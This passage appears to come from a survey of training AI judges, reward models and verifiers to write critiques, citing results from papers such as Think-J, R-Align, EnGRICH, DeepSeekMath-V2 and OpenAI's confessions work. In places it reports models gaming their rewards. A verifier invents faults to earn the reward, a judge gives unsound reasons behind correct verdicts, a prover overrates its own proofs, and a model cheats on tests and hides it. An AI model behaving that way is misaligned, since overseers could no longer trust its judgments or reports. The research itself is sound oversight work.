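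How helpful an explanation seems is a poor guide to whether it informs people. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 35.6% when they did not, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) likewise found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when its reasoning was flawed.

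How much an explanation helps also depends on how well the reader does without it. When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of people again after they had gained practice, people's unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the sentences where the fact-checker was unsure, its quotes no longer made a significant difference, and its full output, with verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than they were with no help.

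## Does training a model to write critiques work better than asking for them?

Most of the judges discussed so far were general language models that researchers prompted for a verdict and sometimes a rationale. Developers can also train models specifically to judge, and these usually do better than prompted ones. But developers can train a judge with or without critiques. To show that training a judge to write critiques helps, an experiment has to compare it with a trained judge of the same size that writes nothing.

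### Adding a critique to a reward model

The usual wordless judge is a reward model. It is a language model with an extra output that gives a single number, the reward, instead of the next token. The training data are pairs of responses in which a person or a stronger model has preferred one. If the preferred response gets the reward r₁ and the other gets r₂, the model's predicted probability of that preference is

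1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

and training raises this probability. For example, rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 give 73%. The model reads each response once, so it has to do all of its reasoning in that single pass.

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, trained reward models to critique a response before scoring it. They first trained Llama 3 models to imitate critiques by the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. Each model then wrote its own critiques of the training responses and learned to score the responses after reading them. On RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter model was 4.65 percentage points more accurate than a reward model of the same size that wrote no critiques. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the gain was 5.84 points. Both were trained only on responses by a small Llama model, so the benchmark's material was new to them.

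Training the reward on the larger model's critiques instead of the model's own lowered accuracy by 5.60 points for the small version and 3.03 for the large one. The small version would then have been about a point worse than the model that writes no critiques. The small version had learned to score after reading good critiques, but had to rely on its own when used.

The benefit was smaller when the reward models had to pick the best of 16 responses to difficult prompts. Critiques raised the win rate of the chosen responses by 1.84 points for the small version and 0.89 for the large one. The model has to write 16 critiques to do this, whereas a model that doesn't write critiques only reads the 16 responses. Averaging the reward over up to 16 critiques per response helped only on reasoning questions, by at most 0.70 points. The critique-writing models were also trained on the larger model's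 critiques, while the others were trained only on its preferences, so part of the gain may come from better training data.

### Verifiers that reason before "Yes" or "No"

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained judges to check solutions to mathematics problems. The judge reasoned through a solution and then answered whether it was correct. The solution's score was the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separately sampled rationales. The baseline was a classifier of the same size that wrote no rationale and was trained on right and wrong solutions.

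The researchers also trained a version that answered "Yes" or "No" immediately. It did about as well as the classifier or slightly better, so the improvement came mainly from the reasoning, not from expressing the score as a word.

The training problems were all grade-school mathematics. To test the verifiers on harder material, the researchers had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 solutions to each problem and used the verifier to select one. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in four sets from a general knowledge benchmark.

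| Problems | One solution, no verifier | Wordless classifier | Reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

Most of the improvement came from having a trained verifier, with or without reasoning. Reasoning added 0.5 to 3.5 points, with the larger gains on the two harder sets. Those sets have only 100 questions each, so the gains there amount to three or four questions.

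The reasoning also takes far more computation. Scoring 32 solutions with 32 rationales each means writing 1,024 rationales per problem, while the classifier only reads the 32 solutions. On competition mathematics, the reasoning verifier needed five solutions to match the classifier's result with 32, or 6.4 times fewer. That saves writing 27 solutions but requires writing 160 rationales. But fewer rationales may be enough, since on grade-school problems, averaging over two beat using the single most likely one.

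In this experiment, the trained verifiers also judged solutions better than Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was prompted to reason and given the same 32 votes. The verifiers were smaller, less capable models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Gemini had written the rationales they learned from, but it had a correct solution to compare against, and the researchers discarded most of the rationales that reached the wrong verdict. The verifiers therefore learned from better critiques than Gemini could write unaided.

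### Reinforcement learning from verdicts

Good critiques to imitate are scarce, but developers have plenty of response pairs with a known preference. Reinforcement learning needs only the preference. A typical version works as follows:

1. The judge receives a pair of responses and writes several judgments, each with reasons and a verdict.
2. A program gives each judgment 1 point for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one.
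3. It subtracts the group's average from each score. If three of four verdicts are right, the right ones get +0.25 and the wrong one gets −0.75.
4. Training makes the text of judgments with a positive result more likely and the text of the others less likely.
5. The updated judge moves on to new pairs, and the process repeats.

In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) trained their judges first on 707 examples with reasons written by DeepSeek-R1, then with reinforcement learning. They compared this with other kinds of training, using the same base models and two sets of human preferences, HelpSteer2 and the fairly noisy HH-RLHF. The table shows percent accuracy on RewardBench.

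| Method | Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, verdict only | 68.8 | 68.8 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Prompted, reasons first | 58.8 | 58.8 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Imitating correct judgments | 72.2 | 74.8 | 79.7 | 79.8 |
| Wordless reward model | 79.7 | 83.9 | 79.0 | 77.3 |
| Critique, then reward | 80.4 | 80.6 | 77.2 | 77.3 |
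| Think-J | 81.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 85.3 |

Think-J scored highest in all four columns, well above prompting. Its lead over the wordless reward model ranged from 0.2 to 8.0 points. The 0.2-point lead is weak evidence because Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of reinforcement learning and reported the better one. Ankner and colleagues' approach, in the fifth row, beat the wordless model in only one column, so its advantage may depend on the training data.

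The results for mathematics and code, where reasoning helped judges most in earlier sections, are hard to reconcile. With Qwen trained on HelpSteer2, Think-J scored 80.4% in these subjects and the wordless model scored 61.4%. But with Llama, the wordless model scored 91.8% and Think-J scored 77.8%.

Longer reasoning didn't help in this experiment. DeepSeek-R1's examples contained a long chain of thought followed by a short explanation, and Huang and colleagues kept only the explanation. A Llama judge that started from these shortened examples reached 84.1% after reinforcement learning. A judge that started from the full examples reached 78.7%, below the 80.8% of a judge that saw no examples.

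Huang and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter Think-J on two benchmarks of response pairs other than RewardBench. Its score rose from 68.3% before training to 79.8% after on one, and from 59.6% to 75.8% on the other.

### Right verdicts with poor reasons

The MetaJudge experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues, described earlier, showed a weakness of this method. Rewarding a judge only for its verdicts gives it no incentive to check the evidence, and its reasons get worse. A correct verdict can also rest partly on an invented error. In one example from *Generative Verifiers*, a solution correctly added 4, 2 and 1.5 hours, but then divided 90 minutes by 7.5 hours without converting the units. The verifier rejected the solution and identified the bad division, but it also marked the correct addition as an error, for supposedly failing to convert 90 minutes to 1.5 hours.

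*R-Align* measured how often judges give poor reasons for correct verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro compared each judge's reasons with a reference rationale and marked them as unsound if they missed the main factors behind the preference. Before training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge was correct on 74.1% of the HelpSteer3 pairs, but it gave unsound reasons for 40.0% of those correct verdicts. Reinforcement learning on verdicts raised its accuracy to 75.5%, but also raised the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons to 46.9%. When the judge earned a reward only if its verdict was correct and its reasons were sound, its accuracy was 76.3% and that share fell to 29.2%.

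Training on verdicts alone didn't always make the reasons worse. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, the share of unsound reasons fell slightly on HelpSteer3, from 45.8% to 44.6%, though it rose on the other two benchmarks. Gemini both wrote the references and compared the reasons with them, so the absolute levels depend on Gemini.

Wang and colleagues report that on creative writing, a type of text outside the MetaJudge training data, agreement with human reasons also fell from 0.239 to 0.168. Rewarding the reasons as well raised it only to 0.253, a much smaller gain than on pairs like those in training.

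The most detailed comparison so far is by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*. They had 60,000 response pairs with known preferences, of which only 12,000 came with human critiques. Their method uses the critiques to train a second model, which writes a checklist of points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A third model marks each point as covered correctly (m points in all), missing (u) or misstated (e). The critique's quality is

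q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that covers three of five points and omits the other two scores 6/8 = 0.75. If it misstates those two instead, it scores 6/10 = 0.60. The judge earns 1 plus a bonus proportional to q for a correct verdict, and nothing for a wrong one, however good the critique.

When all of a judge's attempts at a pair are wrong, they all score 0 and the judge has nothing to learn from. The method then shows the judge the checklist and what one of its critiques lacked, without revealing the right verdict, and lets it try again. Only training requires the checklist and the extra models.

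The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks, in percent. The prompted judges also wrote critiques.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, verdicts only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Also rewarding agreement with human reasons | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Also rewarding a learned score for the critique | 66.3 | 67.2 |
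| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitating human critiques made one judge worse and improved the other by two points. Reinforcement learning on verdicts added three to four points, and EnGRICH added about three more. The two simpler ways of rewarding critiques made little difference, although the first could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques.

Two of the seven benchmarks draw on the same collections as the training data. On the other five, EnGRICH still beat training on verdicts alone by an average of 3.8 points for Qwen and 3.1 for Gemma. Some of this advantage may come from Qwen3.7-Max, a much more capable model that prepared the checklist models' training examples.

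The reward for good critiques accounts for most of the gain. When the Gemma judge was trained with the second attempts but without this reward, it averaged 68.2%, and 25.8% of its correct verdicts came with unreliable critiques, compared with 17.1% when the reward was included. Other models improved their answers more when revising with EnGRICH's critiques than with the other methods' critiques.

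### What a model learns from its judge

Developers mostly train judges in order to train other models with them, so another way to test a judge is to see whether those models improve. *R-Align* trained one model with each of two judges that had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. The rewards rose steadily in both cases, but one model kept improving while the other got much worse. The judge used to train the model that got worse gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 40.0% for the other judge.

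Across the judges in that paper, accuracy poorly predicted how good the trained models would be, with a correlation of 0.37 on HelpSteer3. The share of pairs on which a judge had both the right verdict and sound reasons predicted this much better, with a correlation of 0.95. However, both correlations come from only a handful of judges.

A Qwen3-8B model started with an average score of 53.9 on eight benchmarks, including science, mathematics, code and general conversation. Its average rose to 59.1 with rewards from the untrained 14-billion-parameter judge, 59.4 with rewards from the judge trained on verdicts, and 61.7 with rewards from the judge trained on both verdicts and reasons.

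Li and colleagues ran a similar test with a smaller Qwen model. Its score on a benchmark of following precise instructions fell from 84.8% to 83.7% after training with the verdict-only judge and rose to 87.1% with EnGRICH. Training a judge on verdicts improves its own accuracy, but checking its reasons as well seems to help mainly the models that learn from the judge.

### Checking that the faults in a proof exist

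In mathematics, it is easier to establish whether a fault is real. Wang and colleagues mention a precedent for their method in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in November 2025. DeepSeek trained a verifier to read a proof, describe its faults and give it a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one that is sound apart from minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. At first, the reward depended on how close this score was to an expert's:

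1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

When a proof was flawed, the verifier could earn the full reward by giving the right score and inventing the faults. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. It then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a right score with invented faults earned little.

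The second check raised the average rating of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. The ratings may overstate the improvement, because the verifier had learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier, which gave the ratings, would rate highly.

DeepSeek then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs, the prover. When asked to assess its own proof, the prover tended to call it correct even if the verifier easily found faults. DeepSeek changed this by having the prover write a proof followed by a self-evaluation, and rewarding both:

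0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-evaluation's score) × (rating of its reasons).

A worthless proof earns 0 if the prover rates it perfect, but 0.24 if the prover rates it worthless and describes its real faults. For a proof that deserves 0.5, an accurate self-evaluation earns 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62, while rating the proof perfect earns at most 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50. A perfect proof with an accurate self-evaluation earns 1. The prover therefore does best by finding and fixing faults before it submits the proof.

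The model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. For the Putnam, it generated many proofs, checked each one many times and refined the best, so the score doesn't show how much honest self-evaluation contributed. These problems were new to the model, but it had trained on writing competition proofs.

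### Bringing out self-evaluation with 160 examples

A model may need very little training to predict how a judge will rate its answers. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, had Qwen3-4B-Base answer open-ended questions and rate each answer from 0 to 9 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 rated the same answers. Qwen gave no written reasons for its ratings.

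The researchers call their measure of agreement calibration, but it is the closeness of the two sets of ratings:

(1 − average difference / 9)².

With only a few examples in the prompt, the model scored 0.632 on HelpSteer2 questions, which corresponds to an average difference of a little under two points.

The training alternates between two phases. In the first, the model answers and rates itself, and reinforcement learning rewards both good answers and ratings close to the judge's. In the second, the researchers replace the model's ratings with the judge's and train the model to reproduce those ratings but not the answers. They choose examples from across the range of ratings because otherwise the model would see few very high or very low ones.

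After 15 rounds with the same 160 questions, the score rose to 0.731, an average difference of about 1.3 points. Reinforcement learning alone, with a reward adapted from Damani and colleagues' reward for calibrated confidence, reached 0.675 with about 5,000 questions. The improvement extended to three other sets of open-ended questions, for example from 0.504 to 0.609 on WildBench. It also held with judges not used in training. On HelpSteer2, closeness to Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings rose from 0.585 to 0.670. A second model, Llama-3-8B-Base, improved from 0.501 to 0.749.

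Zhang, Shan and colleagues conclude that the ability was already present and that training only brings it out. Their measure can't fully establish this, because a model can get a high score without telling its good answers from its bad ones. If a judge's ratings differ from their average by 1.5 points, a model that always gives the average would score 0.694, which is higher than the untrained Qwen's score. The trained model's ratings were also close to the judge's for very good and very bad answers, which is better evidence that it can tell them apart. All the judges were language models, so the results don't show whether people would agree with the ratings. Each version was trained only once, so the results also don't show how much the ratings would vary between training runs.

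### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025) trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its own shortcomings. After answering, the model writes a separate report, called a confession, in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, states whether it followed each one and notes any doubts.

Another model judges only whether the confession is honest, and the reward for the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. For example, a model that cheats on a programming test may still earn the reward for passing it, even if it admits the cheating. If a confession lowered the reward for the answer, training would encourage the model to hide what it had done.

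OpenAI tested the model on situations outside the confession training, including ones designed to provoke it into making up facts, violating instructions, cheating on tests and deliberately deceiving. On average, the model both misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often it hides it. A model that misbehaves in 10% of cases and hides 44% of them would get the same figure as one that misbehaves in half of all cases and hides about 9% of them.

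The model often confessed even before this training, and the training made its confessions only modestly more honest. The reward encourages a model to report faults it knows about, but it can't make the model report mistakes it hasn't noticed.
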